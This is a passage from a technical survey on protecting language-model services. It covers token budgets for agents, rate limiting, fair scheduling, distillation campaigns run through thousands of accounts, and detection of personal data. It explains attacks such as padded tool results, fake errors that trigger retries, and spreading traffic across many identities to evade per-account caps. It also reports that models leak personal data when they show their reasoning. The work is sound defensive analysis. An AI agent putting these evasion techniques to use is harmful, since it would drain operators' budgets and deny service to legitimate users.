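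The evidence for enforced limits includes the output cap in Miao and colleagues' server test and the tests of PD3F under hostile load. PD3F is a scheduling system that also ends excessive replies early. The other methods can reduce the computation that reasoning normally takes, and an operator can use them within an enforced limit. The survey favours budgets that adapt to question difficulty, since a fixed budget penalises hard problems. However, an attacker can make an easy question look hard, so an adaptive budget also needs a fixed maximum.

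### TrackShield, an admission cap tested under attack

The most detailed test of an admission cap comes from a camera system. The survey found no comparable measurement for a language-model service. A detector finds objects in each video frame, and a tracker matches them against a pool of objects from earlier frames. The tracker's work grows roughly with the number of new detections times the number of objects in the pool. The tracker keeps unmatched objects in the pool for 30 frames in case, for example, a pedestrian reappears from behind a car.

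SlowTrack, the attack behind the 454-fold tracking slowdown mentioned earlier, alters the video so that the detector reports phantom objects, which accumulate in the pool. A cap of 500 detections per frame does not prevent this buildup, because the pool carries over between frames.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the cap inside the tracker (Gu also led the latency survey). Before each of three matching stages, a guard that is always on admits only a fixed number of tracked objects and new detections. They set these numbers at the 99th percentile of the counts in ordinary video, plus a 1% margin. The guard then allowed at most

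$$24 \times 20 + 4 \times 19 + 2 \times 4 = 564$$

comparisons per frame. Two other controls act when the counts look abnormal for the scene. One limits how many new objects the tracker may add. The other deletes objects that are recent or weakly matched, and it runs only when at least three of the last five frames look abnormal.

They ran the system on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, with a deadline of 50 milliseconds per frame.

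| Condition | Average objects in pool | Tracking time (ms) | Frames past deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100% |
| Attack, limits on new objects and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100% |
| Attack, guard only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three controls | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The guard alone removed most of the extra tracking time, but four frames in five were still late. It kept excluded objects out of the comparisons but left them in the pool, where the tracker still predicted their positions and sorted them. Deleting them removed most of that work. The number of late frames depends on the 50-millisecond deadline. The slowest 1% of ordinary frames already took more than 41 milliseconds, so a small delay was enough to make a frame late. Even without an attack, the system could not meet the commonly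 used 33-millisecond deadline.

On ordinary video, the defence added about a millisecond per frame and slightly reduced accuracy at sensible settings. A standard score that subtracts points for missed objects, false objects and confused identities fell from 57.57 without the defence to 56.75 at a conservative setting and 56.51 at the default. At the most aggressive setting it fell to 17.43, because the deletion rule ran on nearly every frame and removed new objects as soon as they appeared. In a separate test, sparing objects on their first frame and relaxing one other threshold brought the score back to 56.99.

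Under attack, the defended tracker still produced output on time, but at the default setting it missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real objects. Gu and colleagues argue that poor output on time is better than a stalled system because it gives a fallback the chance to respond. That benefit depends on another component detecting that the tracker is missing almost every object.

A second experiment used a tracker that also compares objects by appearance. The attack raised its average tracking time from 108.6 milliseconds to 26.65 seconds. The guard enforced its limit but reduced the average only to 10.94 seconds, still about 100 times the normal time. The appearance comparison took about 10.85 of those seconds because it processed every phantom object before the guard could exclude it.

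### Why limits on separate steps do not bound a task

A token cap on each reply does not limit the total output of an agent's chain of model calls. With a 2,000-token cap, 20 replies can still use 40,000 output tokens. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) exploits this gap.

Delegation can multiply the work further. Suppose an agent starts three helpers, each helper starts three more, and this continues for four levels. There are then

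$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

agents. If each writes one reply, they can produce 242,000 tokens without any reply exceeding its cap. A limit of 20 steps per agent would still allow 2,420 steps in all. Limits on steps and tool calls therefore need to apply to the whole task, with every helper drawing on the same count.

Ordinary software faults cause overruns too. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The most expensive cost about $2,150. Khan's wider catalogue has 110 entries and also includes missing features and requests for them. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries, and runaway delegation accounted for 11. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that they recur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

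### A shared budget for the whole task

The remedy is to give the task one budget and make every helper's allowance part of it. If a parent agent has a budget $B$ and gives its helpers $B_1, B_2, \dots$, then

$$\sum_i B_i \le B$$

and the same rule applies when a helper delegates again. *Agent Contracts* (2026) builds this rule into the agreements under which one agent assigns work to another. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) checks it on six separate resources before any model call. In its example, three helpers receive 120, 30 and 60 seconds from a parent that has 300.

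Dividing the budget correctly does not ensure that the agents keep to it. The monitor in *Agent Contracts* checks spending between actions, and according to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a single call can exceed the budget before the monitor knows what it cost. The solution is to reserve the maximum cost in advance. In *Bounded Autonomy*, all calls pass through a gateway that the agent cannot bypass. Before each model call, the gateway reserves

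$$q = I + O_{\max}$$

where $I$ is the number of input tokens, with a small margin, and $O_{\max}$ the output cap. Suppose a task has 20,000 tokens left and makes a call with 6,000 input tokens and an output cap of 2,000. The gateway reserves 8,000. If the model writes only 400 tokens, the call costs 6,400, the gateway returns 1,600, and 13,600 remain. It refuses any call whose reservation exceeds the remaining balance.

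Over the whole task, the ledger keeps

$$H = S + P + A$$

where $H$ is the total budget, $S$ the tokens already spent, $P$ those reserved for unfinished calls and $A$ those still available. Spending therefore cannot exceed $H$, provided that every call goes through the gateway and none costs more than its reservation.

Two agents running at the same time can spend the same tokens if both read the balance before either subtracts its reservation. Khan reproduced this fault with an unprotected shared counter, which went over budget in all 30 trials. Three safer designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never did. Crashes and duplicated messages can cause similar errors, so Chen and colleagues' gateway keeps the reservation in place when it cannot determine whether a call finished, and does not blindly resend the call.

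Reserving the maximum also ties up tokens that the agent may not use, which can lead an operator to refuse work that would have fitted within the budget. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Using exact token counts brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call.

If every failed subtask received a fresh allowance, an attacker who could make a tool return errors could use retries to exceed the budget. Chen and colleagues give each subtask one allowance, based on what ordinary runs needed. A subtask that runs out can draw only on a recovery pool, which the whole task shares and which is never refilled. The host software also checks the application's own records to confirm that a subtask is complete, so a false claim of success from the agent or a tool does not release the next allowance.

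Tests on customer-service and similar tasks compared the system with the same agent and task plan without these controls. These are the results for a Qwen model at the strongest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Padding added to up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
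| One tool result padded with 512 kilobytes | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The controls saved the most tokens against a single huge tool result. Limiting the size of tool results might account for much of that saving, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the token budget. The controls saved little against false errors, which added few tokens to begin with. Removing the recovery pool lowered the task success rate across all attack levels from 55–64% to 21–31%.

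This design suits tasks with known stages and a database that can confirm each result. An open-ended research assistant has neither. Its operator can still set a total token budget, but will find it harder to divide that budget sensibly or verify progress.

### Attackers who adapt to the limits

Most of these tests used attacks designed for an unprotected system. Gu and colleagues conclude in their survey that none of the defences they reviewed had been tested against delay attacks adapted to that defence, but their own evidence includes an exception. In a system that answers easy image queries locally and sends hard ones to a shared cloud model, researchers tested twelve simple filters meant to remove hostile alterations from the images. Adapted attacks defeated all twelve, causing the system to send at least 99.8% of the altered images to the cloud.

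An enforced cap should hold up better than those filters, since adapting the input does not change the count at which the cap applies. An attacker can still look for work that the cap does not count, such as the appearance comparison in the tracking experiment, which *TrackShield* did not test with attacks aimed at it. The attacker can also deliberately use up the budget so that the legitimate task fails. The attack that reduced task success by 14 points in *Bounded Autonomy* had not been tuned to do this, and a tuned one might do more damage. An attacker with many accounts can also send many requests that each stay just below the cap, and no limit on a single request bounds their total.

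## Sharing capacity among users and limiting their spending

Many services limit how many requests an account may send per minute, regardless of how many tokens the model generates for each one. Suppose the limit is 60 requests a minute. With ordinary 500-token responses, one account uses at most 30,000 tokens a minute. With responses of 18,800 tokens including reasoning, about the *ReasoningBomb* average, the same account can use 1.13 million a minute, or 18,800 a second. The example server from earlier generates 10,000 a second, so one customer can request nearly twice the server's capacity while staying within the limit.

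To hold the hostile account to 30,000 tokens a minute, the operator would have to lower the limit to 1.6 requests a minute, which is too few for an ordinary conversation.

### Token buckets

The token bucket is a common way to limit use over time. Its "tokens" are units of permission, called credits here to avoid confusion with tokens of text. Each account has a bucket that holds at most $b$ credits and refills at $r$ credits a second. Every request uses credits, and the server delays or refuses a request if the bucket has too few.

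Over $t$ seconds, an account can spend whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most $b$, plus whatever flowed in, which is at most $rt$. Its use $U$ therefore satisfies

$$U(t) \le b + rt$$

and $k$ accounts together can use

$$U_k(t) \le k\,(b + rt)$$

The capacity $b$ sets how large a burst the account may send, and $r$ sets its long-run rate. Suppose one credit covers one generated token, with $b = 20{,}000$ and $r = 500$. One account can then use 50,000 tokens in a minute. Without exceeding their limits, twenty accounts can request a million tokens in the first minute, when the example server can generate only 600,000, and then keep the whole server busy indefinitely.

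A simpler limiter counts use and resets the count at the start of each minute. A user can then use up one full allowance in the last second of a minute and another in the next second. A bucket with the same capacity avoids this because it refills gradually.

### Charging for tokens, memory and money

A token-weighted quota sets the price of a request according to its length:

$$q = w_{in}\,n_{in} + w_{out}\,n_{out}$$

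where $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens and the weights $w$ reflect what each kind costs. Output usually gets the higher weight, since every output token needs its own decode step.

The server doesn't know $n_{out}$ when the request arrives. It can reserve the maximum and refund the difference, as the task budgets in the previous section do. Or it can admit any request while the balance is positive and charge for it afterwards, which lets the account overspend. If an account may run $c$ requests at once and each costs at most $q_{max}$, the bound becomes

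$$U(t) \le b + rt + c\,q_{max}$$

Ten simultaneous requests of up to 8,192 tokens each can overshoot by about 82,000 tokens, four times the capacity of the example bucket.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both limited tokens per minute as well as requests per minute, according to their developer documentation. Anthropic counted input and output tokens separately and described its limiter as a token bucket that refills continuously.

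Tokens are a poor measure of memory, though, because an answer's use of the KV cache over time grows with the square of its length. A concurrency limit controls memory use more directly by capping how many requests an account can run at once. An account limited to two concurrent requests can hold at most two growing caches, which total about 12 gigabytes at the end of two 18,800-token answers on the 80-layer model described earlier. If the server generates each answer at 60 tokens a second, the account also can't exceed 120 tokens a second, however many requests it has queued.

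Under a concurrency limit, each request has to occupy one of the user's slots until the server stops computing. If the slot becomes free when the user disconnects, an attacker can request a long answer, disconnect and request another while the server is still working on the first. Concurrency limits also restrict legitimate agents that run several helpers in parallel, so an operator may want to sell extra slots to customers who need them.

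A rate of use that the server can easily handle may still produce a very large bill. An account that uses 500 tokens a second for 30 days consumes about 1.3 billion tokens, which costs nearly $13,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. A spending cap limits the total only if it refuses requests once the money has run out, and some budget settings just send a warning. Spending can also continue past a cap while billing records lag behind.

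If a shared budget has a hard cap, an attacker who uses it up shuts out everyone else. Suppose a company with 200 employees has a monthly budget of $10,000. If it also caps each employee at $200 a month, one stolen login can use at most 2% of the budget. The individual caps add up to $40,000, so the company still needs the overall cap, and it assumes that most employees will use much less than their allowance.

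### Fair scheduling with the Virtual Token Counter

Quotas can waste capacity because an account that has reached its limit has to wait even when the server is idle. An operator can avoid this by setting generous limits, but then loses protection at busy times. Fair scheduling instead divides the available capacity among the accounts with pending requests.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng et al., 2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler for language models that keeps one counter for each client. It adds a request's weighted input tokens when the request enters the batch and weighted output tokens as the model generates them, so it doesn't need to predict the answer's length. Whenever the batch has room, the scheduler admits a request from the client with the lowest counter.

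A client that had been away for an hour would return with a very low counter and could monopolize the server until its counter caught up with the others. To prevent this, the scheduler raises a returning client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, so clients can't save up unused capacity.

For any two clients that always have requests waiting, the weighted service they receive, $W_1$ and $W_2$, stays close over any period:

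$$|W_1 - W_2| \le 2\max(w_{in}L_{in},\; w_{out}M)$$

where $L_{in}$ is the longest input allowed and $M$ the largest number of tokens that fit in the running batch. With weights of 1 and 2, inputs of up to 8,000 tokens and room for 50,000 tokens in the batch, the gap is at most 200,000 weighted tokens. It stays at that figure however long the two clients compete.

This limits what a hostile account gains by sending long requests. If ten accounts are busy, one that sends 18,800-token requests gets about a tenth of the capacity, like the others, and mostly delays its own later requests. But the scheduler divides capacity among accounts regardless of how many people control them, so an attacker with 20 busy accounts gets two-thirds of the server when ten legitimate accounts are also busy.

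Later schedulers defined fairness differently. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) weights usage by application because normal request lengths differ between applications. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) relaxes the serving order so that requests with the same opening text can reuse cached work.

### How PD3F scores its users

The Virtual Token Counter tracks how much each client has used. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to assess whether that use looks like an attack. Its premise is that heavy use alone does not prove hostility, since a legitimate user with a long document also needs a lot of memory.

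When a request finishes, the system has five measurements: running time $T$, peak GPU memory $M$, peak GPU utilisation $G$, input length $L_{in}$ and output length $L_{out}$. It compares them with the averages for past ordinary requests and computes two indices from them. The consumption index is

$$I_c = \frac{\lVert (T, G, L_{out})\rVert}{\lVert (\bar T, \bar G, \bar L_{out})\rVert}$$

where the bars mark averages and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose an average request takes 10 seconds at 90% utilisation and produces 200 tokens, and a new one takes 200 seconds at 100% and produces 4,000. Then $I_c$ is about 18. The published formula adds seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so output length largely determines the result in this example.

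The tendency index $I_t$ measures how closely a request's profile matches that of an ordinary request. It subtracts the mean of $T$, $M$, $L_{in}$ and $L_{out}$ from each of them, then computes the cosine similarity between the result and the average profile, which is 1 when the two have the same shape. This helps distinguish a long document that gets a short answer from a short prompt that gets a very long one.

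For each index, the system calculates a normal range from past ordinary requests. The range runs from $Q_1 - \lambda(Q_3 - Q_1)$ to $Q_3 + \lambda(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles and the operator chooses $\lambda$. The user's score $S$ then changes as follows.

| Latest result | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Both indices normal | Rises by $\gamma / I_c$ |
| Only one index normal | Falls by $\gamma$ |
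| Both indices beyond their thresholds | Falls by $\gamma I_c$ |
| User has waited a long time without service | Rises by $\delta\gamma$, up to the initial score |

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $\delta$, which is at most 1, sets how fast a waiting user recovers. If a score exceeds a fixed multiple of its initial value, the system resets it to just below that initial value, so a user can't build up unlimited credit through good behaviour.

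The score determines the queue order. Each user has a separate queue, which runs first come, first served, and in every round the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores. The score also determines the output limit:

$$L_u = L_{min} + \frac{S_u}{S_{initial}}\,(L_{max} - L_{min})$$

Take a minimum of 1,000 tokens, a maximum of 8,000 and an initial score of 10 with $\gamma = 1$. One request with $I_c = 8$ and both indices beyond their thresholds lowers the score to 2, or 20% of its initial value. The user's next answer then has a limit of

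$$1{,}000 + 0.2 \times 7{,}000 = 2{,}400 \text{ tokens}$$

The formula has no floor, so a negative score would give a limit below the supposed minimum, and implementers should add a floor. The limit is also soft. When an answer reaches it, PD3F makes the end marker more likely at each further step, and more likely still if the text repeats itself. In the tests, attacks limited to 1,000 tokens ended near that length, but a weaker setting let them continue past it.

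### What the tests of PD3F found

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with ten ordinary users, who sent five requests each. The server handled one request at a time and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. The comparison methods were first come, first served and round robin, which takes one request from each user in turn. The table shows requests completed per minute, both without an attack and averaged over three kinds of attack.

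| Model | Attack: first come | Attack: round robin | Attack: PD3F | No attack: first come | No attack: PD3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.64 | 7.27 | 8.54 |
| Llama 70B | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 6.80 | 6.45 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.66 | 5.64 | 6.22 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.51 | 3.45 | 4.16 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

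The attack columns include the hostile requests. For ordinary users' requests alone, Zhang and colleagues report at least twice the throughput of round robin and four times that of first come, first served in most scenarios. In one attack on Llama 70B, removing the output limit increased the time the server was busy from 18,758 to 67,943 seconds. In the same attack, replacing the score-based order with round robin cut ordinary users' throughput from 0.26 to 0.09 requests a minute.

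The paper describes PD3F's performance without an attack as comparable to that of the alternatives, but this is hard to reconcile with the result for Llama 70B. The same 50 ordinary requests took 7,916 seconds with PD3F and 4,750 with first come, first served. Some of that difference may be noise. On Llama 8B, round robin finished in 313 seconds and first come, first served in 413, although the order of requests shouldn't change the total time on a server that runs them one by one. But the gap on Llama 70B is the largest in the comparison, so an operator would want to repeat that test before installing PD3F.

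PD3F's detector had an average precision of about 99% for each attack. But the paper's "false prediction rate" is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users would lose priority. All three attacks also predate *ReasoningBomb*, whose prompts produce coherent reasoning rather than obviously excessive output.

The more basic weakness is that PD3F scores a request only after measuring it. A new account starts with a full score and the maximum output limit, so its first request does its damage before any penalty applies. If the maximum is 8,000 tokens, an attacker who opens 1,000 accounts and uses each once can get 8 million tokens without facing a reduced limit. The attacker may not even need to discard accounts, because the rule that compensates waiting users gradually restores a bad score. The tests used small groups of users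 and did not include a supply of new accounts.

### Priority classes and load shedding

An operator can decide in advance whose requests should wait when demand exceeds capacity. Priority classes put some traffic ahead of the rest, such as logged-in users ahead of anonymous ones or live conversations ahead of overnight jobs. In 2025, OpenAI sold a more expensive tier with faster responses and a cheaper one with slower responses and occasional refused requests.

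Load shedding means refusing work that the server can't finish in time. Suppose the example server has a backlog of 300,000 tokens, which takes 30 seconds to clear, and users' applications time out after 30 seconds. If the server adds another request to the end of the queue, it will compute an answer that nobody receives. Refusing the request before prefill takes almost no computation. The refusal should include a retry time, and clients should spread out their retries, or they will all retry at once and overload the server again.

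*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested Bounded Escalation, which combines these controls, against a flood of fake identities. The test used the image service described earlier, in which small devices pass hard queries to a shared cloud model. Each identity had a token bucket that held enough for five cloud requests and refilled at 0.69 a second. Unauthenticated requests could enter the 64-place queue only while fewer than 32 places were taken, and authenticated requests always went first. An optional shared bucket, which held enough for 20 requests and refilled at 14.95 a second, limited all unauthenticated users together. A refused request got the device's own answer, which was less accurate but already available.

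The attackers sent 25 cloud requests a second. When the requests came from 25 identities, each identity exceeded its refill rate, and individual buckets alone cut the slowest-1% response time for authenticated users from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds. The attackers then split the same traffic among 250 identities, so each sent one cloud request every ten seconds and stayed well below its limit. The response time rose back to 1,730 milliseconds.

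This follows from the formula for $k$ accounts. In one minute, the 250 individual buckets together allow $250 \times (5 + 0.69 \times 60) = 11{,}600$ requests, nearly eight times as many as the attackers were sending. The shared bucket allows $20 + 14.95 \times 60 = 917$, however many accounts there are.

These are the results for the flood from 250 identities. The response times cover only requests that the cloud accepted.

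| Defence | Slowest 1%, authenticated users (ms) | Slowest 1%, all legitimate users (ms) | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Individual buckets only | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without shared bucket | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with shared bucket | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

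Priority alone protected authenticated users, but it made everyone else wait far longer than with no defence. Adding the shared bucket to the other controls cut the slowest-1% response time for all legitimate users from 1.6 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it raised refusals of legitimate unauthenticated requests from 2.8% to 52.1%.

That refusal rate follows almost exactly from the settings. Together, the 13 legitimate unauthenticated users sent about 6 cloud requests a second and the attackers sent 25, for a total of 31. The shared bucket admitted about 15 of these, or 48%, without distinguishing customers from attackers, so it refused a little over half of each group's requests. Attackers still used 59% of the cloud model's capacity, down from 69%. A stricter bucket would have refused more requests from customers as well as attackers.

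Refused users still got an answer, but Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all legitimate requests fell from 89.7% without a defence to 85.5%. A language-model service could do something similar by passing refused requests to a smaller model, but many services have no fallback, so their refused users would get no answer. The experiment simulated the queue using measured running times for an image classifier that handled one request at a time. The bucket arithmetic also applies to a language model that serves requests in batches, but the simulated delays are of little use for predicting that model's delays.

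### Attacks spread over thousands of accounts

Two hundred and fifty identities is a small number compared with recent campaigns. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a statement describing an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI considers the attempt consistent with adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's outputs to help train another.

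The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the figures from that statement. Activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, all using an extraction pattern. It then found related patterns across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

OpenAI found a cluster of suspicious requests that averaged no more than four per user over two days. A quota low enough to stop them would also stop almost every real customer. OpenAI detected the cluster through similarities between prompts, which counting each account's requests separately would not have revealed.

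OpenAI linked a core cluster in the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but did not know whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI did not say in its statement how many succeeded.

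The campaign apparently aimed to copy a model, but the same accounts could also have been used to slow the service down. If 15,000 accounts each sent one request that produced 18,800 tokens, the resulting 282 million tokens would occupy the example server for almost eight hours.

Anthropic has reported similar numbers. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). A later Anthropic report, summarised by Tom's Hardware, describes almost 300,000 requests relayed through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six a day per account.

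Banning accounts one at a time doesn't keep up with this. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned within hours, and that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying traffic with unrelated requests. Coordination among accounts exposed one of the campaigns. Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing across them, which suggested that the operators were spreading the load deliberately.

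OpenAI responded with bans, stricter sign-up controls and monitoring of related networks. By November, the company was removing whole networks of linked accounts, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about a newer OpenAI report. This is quicker than judging each account separately, but a wrong link can cut off many legitimate users at once. For example, students on one university network may share internet addresses and ask very similar questions before an exam.

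### Limiting groups and making accounts cost something

An operator who can link accounts can make them share one usage allowance, which is gentler than banning them. The allowance could cover all accounts that use the same payment card or belong to the same organisation, so that opening more accounts would not give a user more capacity.

*AgentValve* (2026) tested the same idea on payments between AI agents. With $m$ fake identities behind a link of capacity $C$, two simpler policies authorised payments of $mC$. *AgentValve* limits the total capacity that runs from honest participants into the suspect group, which kept authorised payments at $C$ even with 10,000 fake identities. The guarantee depends on the link being scarce. If an attacker can get 1,000 stolen cards, a limit on each card is no better than a limit on each account.

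The alternative is to check that each account belongs to a different person. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites computer scientist John Douceur's result that fake identities are always possible in a system without a central authority to certify real ones. Such an authority could easily control fake identities by issuing one credential per person, for instance by checking government numbers. But it is hard to establish one authority that everyone in the world trusts, and requests for sensitive information drive users away. *Clear Human Web* proposes that European governments issue the credentials and that websites receive only a limited number of anonymous tokens per person in each period.

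This problem hardly arises for a company's internal assistant, because each employee already has one account. A public service that lets anyone sign up can give new accounts a small allowance until they have paid or built up a record. If each new account gets 5,000 tokens a day, 15,000 of them could use 75 million tokens a day. Spread evenly, that is about 870 tokens a second, less than 9% of the example server's capacity. The accounts could still overload the server if all their requests arrived in the same minute, so new accounts also need a shared bucket. The allowance would give a genuine newcomer about ten ordinary answers a day, but it probably wouldn't cover one long piece of reasoning.

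## Detecting and redacting personal data and secrets

Usage limits do not control what an answer contains, so a user who stays within every quota can still receive someone else's password. To prevent this, operators scan text for sensitive items, then either block the text or redact it by removing or replacing those items.

Suppose a company's assistant is about to send this invented answer:

> Maria Keller (maria.keller@example.com) approved the Project Heron refund to card 4111 1111 1111 1111. The billing script logs in with the access key QX7-92LM-A4TD-08VR.

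It contains a person's name, an email address, the name of an unreleased project, a card number and an access key. No single kind of detector reliably finds all five.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression, or regex, describes the shape of a piece of text. A regex for some characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name finds Keller's email address in well under a millisecond. A regex for 16 digits, with or without spaces, finds the card number, but it also matches order numbers and parcel-tracking numbers of the same length.

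A checksum removes most of those accidental matches. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit of the card number, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number is valid only if the total is a multiple of 10, which is true for only one in ten random 16-digit numbers. For the card above, the total is 30.

The checksum doesn't show what a number is for, and a real card number fails it if someone mistypes a digit. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (PII is personally identifiable information), therefore defined a card number by its context. Under their rules, a detector should flag a number that the text presents as a card number even if it fails the checksum, and should ignore 4111 1111 1111 1111 if the text presents it as an order number. An operator can still apply the checksum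 after detection.

Patterns work for access keys whose issuer uses a fixed prefix or layout. The key in the example uses the company's own format, so a pattern finds it only if someone at the company has written one for it. Names have no fixed format. A pattern for two capitalised words would find "Maria Keller", but also job titles, towns and other companies.

### Named-entity recognition

A named-entity recognition (NER) model labels the words in a text that refer to people, places, organisations and so on. It learns from labelled examples and uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise "Maria Keller" without having seen that name before. It may label the project name "Heron" as an organisation, or miss it, but it cannot detect that the project is secret.

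Presidio, an open-source framework that Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns, checksums and nearby context words with an NER model from the language library spaCy. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared Presidio with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal data in a text. They generated 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones from templates. The messy ones had typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations or mixed languages. The table shows recall for five of the nine types of data.

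| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |

Presidio missed email addresses with the punctuation spelled out and card numbers with unusual spacing. If its misses were independent, it would detect all three items in a messy text with one name, one email address and one card number only about 63% of the time (0.951 × 0.952 × 0.700).

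Some of Qwen's misses would not have caused a leak. It often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and included town names in longer addresses, but a redactor would have removed the text in both cases. The low scores for locations are also partly due to the test data, which used randomly invented town names. However, Zafar and Nowaczyk counted any overlap with the right text as a success, so a redactor could leave part of an item visible even when it was counted as found.

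They recommend running all three kinds of detector together. An item then gets through only if every detector misses it, but each detector adds its own false alarms. On the messy text, about half of the items Presidio labelled as dates of birth were something else.

### Matching against an organisation's own records

Only the company knows that Project Heron is unreleased. If it keeps a list of such projects, a simple text search finds the name in the example. The same method works for customers, employees and access keys already on file. It misses projects missing from the list, as well as misspellings and nicknames unless the search allows for variation. If a project is named after a bird, the search will also raise false alarms when someone mentions that bird.

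*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enterprise pipeline that checks prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Incoming text passes through pattern matching, then a named-entity recognition (NER) model, then a comparison with a knowledge graph of the company's projects, products and other entities, built from internal documents. The system blocks high-risk text, asks the user to confirm medium-risk text, and replaces low-risk items with placeholders. In one example, an engineer pastes an error message containing a live access key, and the system blocks it until she removes the key. In another, the system replaces the name of an unreleased project, and the model still drafts a useful plan.

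The paper claims 92% precision, 87% recall and fewer than 12% false positives, but its results tables do not support these figures. On a synthetic set of prompts containing personal data, recall was 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for patterns alone. Removing the NER model or the knowledge graph did not change the results on that set, while removing the patterns cut recall to 15.0%. Results were worse on a synthetic set of business prompts.

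| System | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 68.2% | 40.5% | 78.6% |
| Patterns only | 68.2% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| NER only | 27.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword list | 100% | 61.1% | 50.0% |

A plain keyword list found every unsafe prompt and raised fewer false alarms than SafeGPT. Judging by the percentages, the test had only 22 unsafe prompts and 28 safe ones, so the keywords may have suited the way the researchers wrote it. Desai and colleagues say the knowledge graph flagged internal names in harmless contexts, which they describe as a deliberate preference for blocking too much. An assistant that interrupts four in five harmless requests would be hard to use for ordinary work.

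### A language model as judge

A language model can read the whole answer and apply a written policy. It could infer from "logs in with" that the odd string in the example is a credential, even without a pattern for it. It could also flag Project Heron if the policy lists unreleased projects. But a language model is slower than pattern matching, its errors are harder to predict, and the text it reads may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

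A judge can also leak data. Early versions of the judge developed in *Safer Reasoning Traces* gave long replies that risked repeating the sensitive text. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) fixed this by forbidding repetition and allowing only a strict output format. An operator who logs a judge's explanations should protect those logs as carefully as the answers.

### Leakage through visible reasoning

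Ahrend and colleagues focused mainly on the reasoning that some applications display or log along with the answer. They gave six models a synthetic item of personal data, under a policy against restating such data, and then asked for it. They repeated this 100 times for each of 11 types of data. In one condition they asked directly, and in the other they also asked the model to explain its steps. They counted a leak when the item reappeared word for word in the reasoning or the answer.

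Average leakage rose from 52.3% to 86.3% when the models were asked for their reasoning steps. It rose from 16.8% to 63.7% for o3 and from 92.5% to 99.5% for Mixtral. Llama 3.3 revealed social security numbers in response to 4% of direct requests and all requests for reasoning steps.

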